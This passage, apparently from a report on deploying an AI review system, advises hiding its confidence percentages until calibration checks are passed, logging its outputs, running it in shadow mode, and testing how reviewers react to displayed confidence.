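However, Fisch and colleagues note that a model can still make a prediction while withholding its confidence or attaching a warning to it. Until the system has passed the average-gap stage, the office can show the conclusion and its citations, list any missing documents, and hide the percentage. It also shouldn't use the hidden percentage to decide which files skip review. If reviewers insist on seeing the percentage, the office can label it "not yet checked against outcomes", but this is weaker than hiding it because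 some readers will probably rely on the number anyway.

After the average-gap stage, the office could print the system's overall record, such as "right on 90 of the last 110 settled files". Readers can use this record without trusting the individual percentages. After coarse calibration, the office can print the measured success rate for each of the two levels.

From the first day, the office should log every conclusion, its stated confidence, and the version of the system that produced them. If the system passes all the gates without a repair, the cases that reviewers settled in the meantime count towards calibration, so the gates cause no delay. If it needs a repair, the office still has the files and rulings for a rerun.

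In the first weeks, the office can also run the system in what Vasey and colleagues call shadow mode, where its output doesn't affect any decision. Reviewers then rule without seeing its conclusion, so their rulings are independent of it. The office should choose the files for settlement at random, because a sample of files that reviewers found suspicious would make the system look worse than it is.

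Shadow mode can't show how reviewers respond to a stated confidence. For radiotherapy, *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends documenting how clinicians review, override or act on a model's advice, without waiting to establish its accuracy. The office can do this safely by giving reviewers old cases that colleagues have already settled, showing the confidence percentage on half of them, and comparing how often reviewers accept a wrong conclusion with and without it.
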